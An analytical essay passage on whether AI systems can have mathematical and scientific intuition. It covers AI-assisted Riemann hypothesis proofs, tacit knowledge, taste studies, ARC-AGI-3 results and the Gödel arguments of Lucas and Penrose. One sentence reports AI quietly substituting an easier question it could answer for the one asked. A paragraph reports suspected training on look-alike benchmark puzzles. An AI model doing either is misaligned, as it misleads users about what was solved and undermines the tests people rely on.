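On 6 October, OpenAI had announced a new idea connected with Stepanov's method. Alpöge writes that he set out to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and that he guided the project to the corresponding situation for the real problem. There, repeated zeros were replaced by a chain of operations called theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. These functions are descendants of the Fuchsian functions that Poincaré was studying before he stepped onto the omnibus. Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him from that point.

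He gives one example of what Claude contributed. The argument needed a chain of some definite length, and Claude suggested √*X*, where *X* is the size of the range of numbers under study. Outlines of the proof describe a trade-off in which a longer chain strengthens the result in proportion to its length, while some of the costs grow with the square of the length. In a toy version of this trade-off, the error for a chain of length *m* is

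*X*/*m* + *m*

When *X* is 100, a chain of 5 gives an error of 25, a chain of 10 gives 20 and a chain of 20 gives 25. The best length is always √*X*, which gives an error of 2√*X*, about the size that the Riemann hypothesis allows.

Alpöge wrote that this one line would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and added, "And yet, what else could it be?" People react in much the same way to the answer *sky* in the puzzle about *dive*, *light* and *rocket*. Claude's suggestion looks like a good intuition by the standards we apply to people. But Claude may have considered many lengths before suggesting it, and we can't tell from the note whether it did.

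Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, thought that Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. He compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in remarks to the *New York Times*, reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* The comparison fits Alpöge's account of the early stages better than his account of the later ones, when he said the mathematics went beyond what he had mastered.

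The finished proofs are also evidence. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says that researchers analysing OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis found many familiar ideas. People had toyed with these ideas, he says, but perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity to put together" the proof. At first glance, the Riemann proof struck him as completely different.

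An insight can be intuitive even if it combines familiar ideas, and Poincaré's also joined two subjects he already knew. Tao had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis because they expect a proof to require either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. If he was right, the proof contains one or the other, and the credit for it belongs jointly to Alpöge, Claude and whoever or whatever produced the idea that OpenAI announced in October.

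The first version was more than 200 times as long as the one that followed five days later. Claude may have wandered a great deal, or it may only have written very wordy code.

Human discovery involves a lot of search too. In *Terence Tao*, Patel asks Tao to tell the story of Johannes Kepler, who noticed that the gaps between the planets' orbits almost matched a nested set of regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron. Kepler thought the theory was beautiful, but it was false. He tried other ideas for years before finding his laws of planetary motion. In the heading for this part of the interview, Patel calls Kepler "a high temperature LLM", meaning a language model set to choose unlikely words more often. If we credit Kepler with intuition despite his many failures, then many failed attempts don't by themselves show that a machine lacks it.

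The failures that companies rarely publish would provide better evidence. Tao complains that companies announce successes but often leave out how many attempts they made, how much computing they used and how much people helped. A complete record would show whether the system found the successful approach in its first few tries or after thousands. Epoch's test comes closer to this because it fixed the budget in advance. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or five when all attempts counted, so extra attempts helped but left 63 unsolved.

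A more direct experiment would ask a model to rank a list of approaches before trying any, then give each the same budget and see whether the highly ranked ones succeeded more often. This would test for Tao's sense of smell as Bowers tested for hunches about word puzzles. Anqi Zhang's simple program could detect from a model's internal activity whether its partial answers were right, which suggests that models hold some information of this kind. But those were answers to ordinary test problems, and it is easier to judge whether an answer is right than whether an unfinished line of research will succeed.

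### Choosing a problem worth solving

The organisers of First Proof divided research into finding a good question, developing a framework for attacking it, and solving it. They tested only the last stage, because in February they considered the first two beyond AI's abilities. The Riemann result has weakened their view about developing frameworks, since Claude apparently supplied a good part of the one used. It has no bearing on finding good questions, because Riemann posed this one 167 years ago and it was obviously worth answering.

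*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, gave AI agents more freedom. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, received research questions from two unpublished machine learning projects and had to produce their own results. They did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both sets of results. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol led to much the same outcome. Two projects are a very small sample, and the researchers may have favoured their own approach. Even so, the agents fell short on work that had no answer key, at a time when similar systems were producing publishable proofs.

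Researchers already had some reason to expect this. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helped organise First Proof, found that AI sometimes replaced her question with a different one it could answer from the literature. Tao also noticed in August 2026 that AI-written proofs have nearly perfect grammar but often give too much space to trivial steps and too little to the most interesting and original ones. A system that could tell which of its steps were interesting should be able to give them more space. But it might be able to tell and still write badly, just as Claude could add numbers by a method it did not describe.

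A correct proof can matter much less than the ideas behind it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) contrasts two nineteenth-century mathematicians, Niels Henrik Abel and Évariste Galois. Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, such as *x*⁵ − *x* − 1 = 0. Galois developed a framework that explains which equations have such solutions. The paper points out that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra.

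Measuring AI by the number of problems it solves would miss this difference. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) suggests that proof became so important in mathematics because it was the only way to check intuitions on a large scale, and that proofs were never the main thing of value. Tao's own essay treats problem solving as the first step in a longer process, which continues with checking, explaining and publishing the proof and ends when the proof enters the textbooks. The essay says little about where conjectures come from.

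By late 2026 Tao himself saw the human advantage in skills such as asking new questions and explaining intuitively why a theorem is true, rather than in noticing wrong turns. In a lecture on 9 October, he argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends and that pursuing it blindly was now harming mathematics, The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports. At Harvard he advised mathematicians to leave the technical search for solutions to AI and concentrate on what people still do much better, such as asking these questions and giving these explanations, according to CafeF's *'Thần đồng toán học' Terence Tao kêu gọi chuyển sang Toán học* (2026).

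Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, doubts that this advantage will last. In July he predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including at proposing new conjectures and insightful definitions. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann announcements came later and have made the part about proofs look much more plausible. The part about conjectures and definitions is harder to assess, because a computer can check a proof in a day, while mathematicians can take decades to find out whether a definition is good.

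Claude's result on the zeta function in August is a small piece of evidence for Tsimerman's view. Nobody had asked for the result, which came out of the failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic says that Claude was sceptical of it at first, then offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. So Claude had at least picked out something worth reporting. But the result extended work that mathematicians had already published, and it took two of Anthropic's own mathematicians to establish what was new in it.

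## Which kinds of intuition are hard to learn from data?

Mathematical proofs suit machine learning because a program can check them. Most of what people call intuition can't be checked this way. A sceptic can therefore argue that some intuitions leave too few records, or get too little feedback, for a machine to learn them, while still accepting everything machines have done in Go, chess and mathematics. Kahneman and Klein set similar conditions for human experts' intuition.

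Intuition about whether a new line of research deserves ten years of work, for example, is hard to learn from data. Progress may not show for years. Experts mostly discuss such choices in private, they disagree about what would count as success, and nobody has faced quite the same choice before. Each of these obstacles could be permanent, or better data or training methods could remove it.

### Problems that show no progress until the end

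In an essay in The MIT Press Reader, Herbert Roitblat distinguishes path problems from insight problems. In a path problem, such as the Towers of Hanoi, the solver knows the starting state, the goal, and the moves between states. In an insight problem, the solver has none of these and must first find a useful way to represent the problem.

In one of Roitblat's examples, a drawer holds five black socks for every four brown ones, and the solver must say how many to remove to be certain of a matching pair. Many educated people start calculating with the ratio, but it is irrelevant. There are only two colours, so any three socks include a pair. Another puzzle is to continue the sequence 8, 5, 4, 9. The next numbers are 1, 7, 6, because the digits are in alphabetical order of their English names. Arithmetic doesn't help the solver see this order.

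A program that learns by trial can need many more tries when it gets no feedback along the way. Suppose a lock has four dials with ten digits each. If every dial clicks at the right digit, 40 tries are enough. If the lock gives no sign until all four digits are right, opening it could take 10,000. An insight problem also gives no feedback on partial progress, and nobody has listed the possible answers to try.

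Polanyi thought that people find their way in such cases because seeing a problem already involves a tacit sense of its solution. Herbert Simon replied that a solver needs only a way to generate candidates and a test that recognises a solution, with rules of thumb that people can state to guide the search. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) argues that the programs from AlphaGo onwards support only half of this reply. Generating and testing candidates does suffice, but learned weights guide the search, and nobody can state what those weights contain. Much of the paper is speculative, but this point fits what DeepMind reported about AlphaGo.

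Training on many problems adjusts a model's weights, which can then guide its search on a new one. Roitblat's example of the bridges of Königsberg shows how this might work. The city had seven bridges joining four areas of land, and the question was whether anyone could cross each bridge exactly once in a single walk. A walker who passes through an area uses two of its bridges, one to enter and one to leave, so only the areas where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. All four areas of Königsberg had an odd number, so no such walk exists. The first solver needed insight to find this rule, but anyone who understands it can answer the same question about another city by counting. Whether a problem requires insight therefore depends partly on what the solver has seen before.

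This reply to the sceptic works only if a model's experience carries over to really new problems. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, doubt that it does. Their evidence comes from the Monty Hall game, in which one of three doors hides a car and the others hide goats. A contestant picks door A, the host opens door C to show a goat, and the contestant may switch to B. Switching wins the car two times in three. In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed the glass doors online or developers had corrected the answer by hand, not because the models reasoned better.

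In April 2025, researchers tried a new version of the Monty Hall problem in which the contestants are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 language models they asked recommended switching doors. But a contestant who wants a goat should stay with door A, the first choice, which hides a goat two times in three. All ten people whose answers were counted considered that a goat might now be worth more than a car, although some of them got the odds wrong.

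The comparison is not entirely fair. Collins and Thorne received 14 replies and rejected four, two of them for lacking an explanation. They had also just explained the standard solution to the respondents, who could guess that the new question had a catch. But the models' failure fits a wider pattern, which researchers call overshadowing, in which a small change to a problem is missed because the problem is so familiar. GPT-4o said that a cat had a 50 per cent chance of survival even though it was already dead when it went into Schrödinger's box. People make the same kind of mistake when they use the ratio of socks in their calculations.

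Collins and Thorne expect models to solve the apocalypse version within a year or two, once people have written about it. They may well be right, but this prediction makes their explanation hard to test, because they can attribute any later success to new text. Only a steady supply of unpublished puzzles could show whether models are getting better at insight.

The lack of partial progress is therefore a limit of current methods, and its severity depends on how much learning transfers between problems. It would be a limit in principle only for a problem unlike any other, and people would have no basis for intuition about such a problem either. Roitblat predicts only that computers will lag behind people "for some time" on problems that need creativity or common sense.

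### Knowledge that experts never write down

The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three types of tacit knowledge. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but have not, sometimes because nobody has noticed that it matters. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person acquires it by taking part in the group's life.

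His example of the relational type is an early carbon dioxide laser. Scientists who built one from a circuit diagram would naturally leave its heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work. A group that had a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode, which kept the connecting lead short. A long lead has more inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, and this laser needed a very sudden pulse. A circuit diagram shows which parts a wire connects but not how long the wire should be. Visitors could copy the arrangement without understanding it, and the explanation became widely known and appeared in print only later.

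*Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of scientists who work in laboratories and in the field, gives examples closer to the somatic type. The scientists judge problems on the spot by sight, touch and smell. One said that AI could help with small pieces of an experiment but could not plan a whole one, because it lacked knowledge of how the stations in the laboratory fitted together. These are the scientists' opinions about current tools. The problem looks like a shortage of data and equipment, since cameras and other sensors could record some of what the tools lack, and a robot could practise.

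Collective knowledge is the hardest of the three for a machine to learn. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who claimed that the standard type of detector could not work. The paper looked respectable, and one physicist remarked, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." But they recognised it as fringe work and chose not to study it further, knowing that they might be ignoring a major discovery. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the author had achieved little, and the citations stayed within a small group. They also mentioned the paper's style and said it was a typical attack on relativity, a cause that most physicists had long stopped taking seriously.

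Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to tell promising new ideas from bad ones mainly by talking to one another in small, closed groups. Hardly anything is written about an idea when it is new, so a language model that learns from text cannot tell whether the idea is promising until experts have argued about it and published their conclusions. Counting how often an idea appears in print would not help, because good and bad ideas are equally rare at first.

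This argument is strong for very new ideas but weaker for the fringe paper, because an author's record and a journal's citations are public and a program can examine both. Collins and Thorne reply that nobody knows how much self-citation is too much, and admit that their own paper cites Collins a great deal. They also concede that models might learn similar standards from text alone, but they did not test this by showing the fringe paper to any models.

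A related test does not settle the matter. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, asked several models to write up an imaginary discovery by the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO. It involved a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 suns. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected the pair. As two such objects spiral together, the frequency of their waves rises until the last stable orbit, where it is roughly

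4,400 hertz / (total mass in suns)

The frequency here is about 4 hertz, and LIGO detects very little below 10. But both facts are in the published literature, so the models failed to use written knowledge. The researchers also asked the models to write a paper without asking whether the discovery was possible. When they asked ChatGPT direct physics questions, two experts rated most of its answers between 7 and 9 out of 10.

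If the missing knowledge is in conversations, recording them could capture it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes using language models to extract tacit knowledge from expert mathematics tutors' conversations. The extracted knowledge improved the quality of responses more than the experts' own accounts of what they knew did, and novices who trained on it came significantly closer to the experts. Similarly, the neonatal nurses' skill had become teachable only after outsiders studied real cases. Tutoring is an easy test, though, because most of the skill is in the conversation itself, whereas physicists develop their judgement over years of unrecorded meetings and arguments.

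Collins's own career supports the reply. He is not a physicist, but he spent 45 years among gravitational-wave researchers and evidently learned a lot by listening to them. He twice passed a test in which judges tried to tell him apart from a real physicist. Collins and Thorne accept that a language model could join such a group and learn in the same way, though they think it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, as Collins does. They also warn against training models on everybody's conversations, since expert groups protect new ideas partly by controlling who takes part, which is a reason to choose the conversations carefully.

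Relational and collective knowledge are mostly out of reach because of current data. Collective knowledge is also hard for current methods, because a group keeps changing its mind while a model's weights stay fixed after training. The model would need regular retraining or some way to keep learning, and the physicists would have to give it access to their discussions.

### Taste without a checkable answer

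Experts may agree that a proof is elegant or a story gripping without being able to say why. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of such a judgement people can put into words. They collected 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including mathematics, programming, law, fiction and humour. The judgements were choices people had already made, such as which papers a conference accepted or which stories readers voted for.

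Spangher and colleagues built three predictors for each of 42 tasks. The *verifiable* one used only checks that a computer program can perform, such as whether a code change makes failing tests pass. The *articulable* one added criteria stated in words, such as whether every inference in a proof is justified, and a language model scored each text on these criteria. The full predictor was a language model also trained directly on the texts and on people's choices. The researchers treat whatever it could predict beyond the stated criteria as potentially tacit.

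They compared the predictors by AUC, the measure from the study of retinal photographs, on which 0.5 is guesswork. The share of a preference that the criteria capture is

(AUC of the stated criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full predictor − 0.5)

For stories on a Reddit writing forum, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full predictor 0.792. Those scores are 0.165 and 0.292 above a baseline of 0.5, so the criteria missed 43 per cent of what the full predictor had learned.

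Perhaps the researchers had just failed to think of the right criteria. They used four automatic methods to search for them, and then estimated how much more a longer search would find. The estimate uses the same idea as counting the fish in a lake by marking them. If most of the fish in the latest catch already carry a mark, there are probably few left to find. Suppose the last round of the search raised the AUC by 0.01, and 20 per cent of the criteria it proposed were new. If each further round adds a fifth as much as the one before, all future rounds together add only

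0.01 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.0025

For the Reddit stories, Spangher and colleagues estimated that the criteria would reach only about 0.668 even with an endless search. They also removed the influence of irrelevant clues, such as the time of day someone posted a text.

Stated criteria captured at least 85 per cent of the predictable part of people's preferences in programming, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 per cent in humour, fiction and peer review. Individual tasks varied more, with a range of 74 to 92 per cent in mathematics. Jokes were surprisingly easy to explain, as criteria captured about 85 per cent of the predictable part of readers' votes. Criteria tended to capture less when more people took part in a judgement, which fits Collins's idea of collective knowledge, though the correlation was moderate (0.46 across 28 tasks).

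The gaps also affected which texts the predictors chose. When the criteria and the full predictor picked different academic papers as the one that would be highly cited, the full predictor was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria. For accepted answers on a mathematics forum, it was right 1.4 times as often.

These results suggest that taste is hard to write down, but they don't show that machines can't learn it, because the "tacit" part in this study is, by construction, something a neural network learned from examples. The study did not measure whether human taste contains anything beyond that, and Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the gaps they found are tacit knowledge in Polanyi's or Collins's sense. Votes and citations reflect fashion as well as quality, so a model that predicts them may have learned what is popular rather than what is good.

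The problem is more immediate for companies that train models by rewarding answers that meet written criteria and pass automatic checks. Spangher and colleagues had language models write a pool of answers to each of many prompts, then compared the answers that the full predictor and the criteria ranked highest. The full predictor's top answer ranked about 70 per cent of the way up the criteria's list, while the criteria's top answer ranked only about 60 per cent of the way up the full predictor's. This suggests that choosing by stated criteria loses some of the unstated quality. But the difference is small, no people judged these answers, and the researchers did not train a model on either ranking.

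Spangher and colleagues advise developers to measure the gap for each task. Instructions and written criteria are probably enough when the gap is small, but a model may need to learn from people's choices when it is large. If that fails too, people should keep making the decision. Criteria can still fall short when the gap is small, because some choices are very close. On the mathematics forum, the gap was smaller for accepted answers than for votes, yet relying on the criteria lowered accuracy by nearly seven percentage points for accepted answers and by less than two for votes.

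They offer the advice about leaving tasks to people as speculation. Their clearest example is a genuine love letter, which Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch had also used. A machine might write a better letter than the sender could, but it would still not be the sender's letter. This is a limit in principle, but it concerns who wrote the letter, not how much skill it took. Most other matters of taste are hard to learn because current methods often reward only what somebody can state. If good judgements are rare or take decades, as with the value of a new mathematical definition, the data are missing as well.

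### Unfamiliar situations and little experience

People can often cope with a new situation after a few minutes of trying things out. The ARC Prize Foundation built 135 small computer games, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), to test whether AI systems can do the same. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games have no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. They contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on ideas that the designers expect everyone to have, for example that objects persist and can bump into one another.

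A system scores well only if it needs few actions. If a fairly good human player completes a level in *h* actions and the system takes *a*, its score for that level is

(*h*/*a*)²

up to a limit slightly above the human level. Taking twice as many actions as the person earns 25 per cent, and taking ten times as many earns 1 per cent, so trying everything is useless. The foundation says that people can solve all the games. This means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, and not that an average person would finish them all.

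When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. The foundation argued that reasoning models worked well only where they already knew the field and could get exact feedback. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent by July. The previous record was 7.8 per cent, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for GPT-6 Astra in September, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

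The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work.

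Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent using the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter run at high effort also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had noticed the same problem with its earlier model. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it says it was puzzled by the low scores of a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. With retained reasoning and condensed conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to 38.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, who designed the test, accepted general settings that any customer can use, but not software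 built for these games. By that standard, 99.9 per cent is a reasonable measure of what the whole system can do. The right figure to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent is 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

Results from December are higher still. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent with the adapter. Tufa Labs won a separate competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56 per cent, using a system that can run offline.

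Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize found that it wrote down the mechanics of a game as logical rules, in a shorthand of its own. Working out rules during play could be called explicit reasoning and not intuition, but it let Astra cope with unfamiliar situations, which sceptics had said machines could not do.

The games may not have been as unfamiliar as they look. In its paper, the foundation describes how a developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with two earlier versions of its test. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's code for colours, such as 3 for green, though nobody had given it that code. The format of ARC-AGI-3 has been public since March, so developers could have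 trained later models on similar games. However, the official scores come from hidden games that the designers deliberately made different from the public ones.

Results on another set of private puzzle games, Guanghan Ning's Witness, give some reason for doubt. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. The model stated the hidden rules before its first move when a game used common mechanics, but it scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, although his test can't show what training data Anthropic used. The pattern also limits the reply about insight problems, because experience with other puzzles seems to have helped most when the new puzzle was similar.

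Unfamiliarity therefore does not prevent learning in principle, and current methods have largely overcome it for short games, at least when the system keeps its memory. But a model's weights do not change during a game, so it loses what it worked out unless the software saves it. The games also allow many actions and show the player when a level ends, whereas someone choosing a line of research may get one attempt and wait ten years for the result. Better methods could learn more from that one result, but neither a person nor a machine can learn a reliable intuition from it alone.

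## Does the argument rule out reaching general intelligence by gradual engineering?

Missing data and slow feedback make some kinds of intuition harder to learn than others. The sceptic originally drew a much broader conclusion, that gradual engineering will never reach general intelligence, however much data engineers collect, because machine learning advances by small explicit steps.

### Building by small steps

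The argument rules out gradual engineering only if a system that people build in small steps must also work in small steps. Ruoss's chess network is a counterexample. Engineers developed it through changes they could measure and write down, but nobody can turn its evaluation of a position into a list of steps that a player could use.

Natural selection built the human brain by small steps. Offspring differed slightly from their parents, variants that left more descendants spread, and no theory of intelligence guided the process. Yet the human brain is capable of sudden insight, such as the idea that came to Poincaré as he stepped onto an omnibus. A system that develops by small steps therefore doesn't have to think in small steps.

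A sceptic can answer that evolution had more time and more trials than any company has. Nervous systems appeared more than 500 million years ago, and every animal since then has been, in effect, a trial. So evolution shows that small steps can lead to intuition, but engineers might still fail to find such steps in a reasonable time.

Gradual engineering might fail because some improvements need several changes at once. Suppose a team has 100 possible changes, none of which helps alone, but one group of three helps a great deal when combined. Testing the changes one at a time takes 100 experiments and finds nothing, while testing every group of three takes 161,700 experiments.

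Neural networks were nearly abandoned in this way. Researchers knew how to train networks with several layers by the late 1980s, but for most of the next two decades other methods did as well or better on many tasks. Neural networks clearly outperformed other methods at image recognition in 2012, when researchers trained them on more than a million labelled photographs, using graphics chips that made training much faster. A team that kept only the best-scoring method each year would have dropped them long before then. Some researchers kept working on them because they believed the approach would eventually succeed.

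The argument leaves only the concern that gradual engineering may stall well short of general intelligence, because measurable improvements could lead to a point where no further small change helps.

### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus returned to this worry in 2012 under the name *first-step fallacy*, which he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People commit the fallacy when they treat an early success as a first step and assume that the remaining steps will succeed too. Dreyfus compared them to someone who climbs a hill and expects to reach the sky by climbing further.

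AI researchers had given Dreyfus plenty to criticize. In 1957 Herbert Simon announced that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in "a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*). A review of Dreyfus's first book in The New York Review of Books agreed that small early successes had led to overconfidence, both among researchers who copied human ways of solving problems and among those who wanted intelligent machines by any means.

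Later events support Dreyfus in one important respect. Dreyfus and Dreyfus distinguish two early schools of AI, one that used logic and another that used statistics. Simon belonged to the first, while today's language models descend mainly from the second. To get to these models, researchers had to abandon the first approach and go back to the second, rather than improve Simon's programs bit by bit.

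But a method that has early success sometimes does reach its goal. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 still searched through possible moves, as the programs of the 1950s had, with far better hardware and many refinements. Someone who had called chess programming a first-step fallacy in 1968 would have been right that Simon and Newell were too optimistic about the timing, but wrong that the approach would fail.

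The fallacy is therefore a reason to distrust forecasts based only on early success. Dreyfus went further and wrote that there was no reason to think people were making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible. This further claim needs its own evidence.

### The bitter lesson

One reply to Dreyfus is that some methods keep working when researchers apply them to new problems. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, argued that this is the main lesson of 70 years of AI research. He thought researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge into programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but the gains levelled off, and more general methods that used much more computation later overtook these programs.

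His first example was chess, where many researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game were dismayed when a simpler program based on massive search won. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to the search. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same money buys about 1,000 times as much after 20 years, and hand-written advice about Go was unlikely to improve that fast.

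Speech recognition and computer vision followed the same pattern. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical programs that did more calculation beat programs that had been given knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Early vision programs looked for edges or for simple solid shapes that their designers had chosen. According to Sutton, modern networks have discarded all of that and keep only a few general assumptions, such as that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture.

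Sutton agrees with much of what Dreyfus said about the mind. He calls its contents "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and thinks researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe them. He concludes that people should build only the methods that can find this complexity. Dreyfus saw the same complexity as an obstacle to the whole project of AI, because the researchers he criticised were trying to write it down.

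Sutton's argument is a good reply to the claim that progress in AI has been a series of unconnected tricks. But it generalises from past successes, and in all of his examples people could say exactly what counted as success, such as a won game or a correctly transcribed word. Search and learning need a measure of success, and experts often lack one when they judge a new line of research. People also chose the few assumptions that Sutton says remain in vision networks.

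Sutton himself does not think the lesson guarantees success for language models. He told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that he doubted they were the right starting point, because they learn to imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions.

### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

If part of human thought were uncomputable, no approach would produce general intelligence on a digital computer. The best-known attempt to prove that some human thought is uncomputable begins with a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

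Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which have axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. A program can check every derivation. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel proved that no consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic can prove every true statement about whole numbers.

He did this by assigning a number to every formula and every proof, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about proofs. For any such system *F*, he could then construct a statement *G* that amounts to

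*G*: *F* contains no proof of *G*.

Suppose *F* contained a proof of *G*. A program could check that proof, so *F* could also prove that the proof exists, which contradicts *G*. *F* would then be inconsistent. So if *F* is consistent, it contains no proof of *G*. That is what *G* states, so *G* is true.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1959 that this separates minds from machines. Any machine that produces mathematical truths corresponds to some formal system, and that system cannot prove its own *G*. Lucas could follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *G* was true. He therefore concluded that no machine could accurately model his mind.

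The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He asked readers to suppose that mathematicians find truths by following some procedure *F* that they know to be reliable. They could then work out that *F*'s *G* is true, which *F* cannot do, so *F* could not be the whole of their ability. Penrose concluded that human understanding is not a computation. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that quantum effects inside brain cells make this understanding possible.

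Most philosophers and logicians reject the argument, usually because of its premise about consistency. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* *F* is consistent, *then* *G* is true, and *F* can prove this conditional too. To assert *G* itself, a person has to know that *F* is consistent, and Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent *F* cannot prove that. So for the argument to work, Lucas must be able to recognise that the machine is consistent, which the machine cannot do.

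Mathematicians have good reasons to believe that a short list of axioms about arithmetic is consistent. But the argument is about a machine that can do all the mathematics Lucas can, and its program might be as long and unreadable as the weights of a large network. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that Lucas has no way of knowing whether such a machine is consistent.

We also don't know that people are consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years deriving arithmetic from a handful of axioms. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the axioms led to a contradiction involving the set of all sets that do not contain themselves.

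Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. People do differ from formal systems in this way, but a program can also make mistakes and correct them. Its changing conclusions are not the theorems of one fixed system, even though the computer follows exact rules to produce them. Turing had made much the same point in a 1947 lecture, saying that the theorems rule out a machine that is both infallible and intelligent but do not limit how intelligent a fallible machine can be.

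The philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated the weakness with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but this doesn't mean they have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

Gödel was more cautious than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mind could ever solve. He believed that the mind does surpass every machine but did not claim to have proved it. He also allowed that a machine equal to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even find it by experiment, though they could never prove that it was equal. Gradual engineering is close to this kind of search by experiment.

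Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would not explain ordinary mathematical discovery. Ramanujan's answer to the street puzzle and the connection Poincaré found between two subjects both follow from standard axioms, so a machine that searches for proofs could in principle reach them. A proof written in Lean is a derivation in a formal system, so Gödel's theorem does not put it beyond a machine.

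### Intuition and ingenuity

Turing looked for a way round Gödel's theorem in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939. He described mathematical reasoning as a combination of intuition and ingenuity. *Intuition* is the ability to make spontaneous judgements without conscious reasoning. *Ingenuity* is the ability to arrange statements, diagrams and the like so that nobody would seriously doubt the judgements left to intuition.

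A formal system limits the need for intuition to the choice of axioms and rules. After that, a program can work through the possible derivations until it reaches the one needed, so exhaustive search can replace ingenuity. Before Gödel, some mathematicians hoped that one system would be enough for all of mathematics, which would have eliminated the need for intuition.

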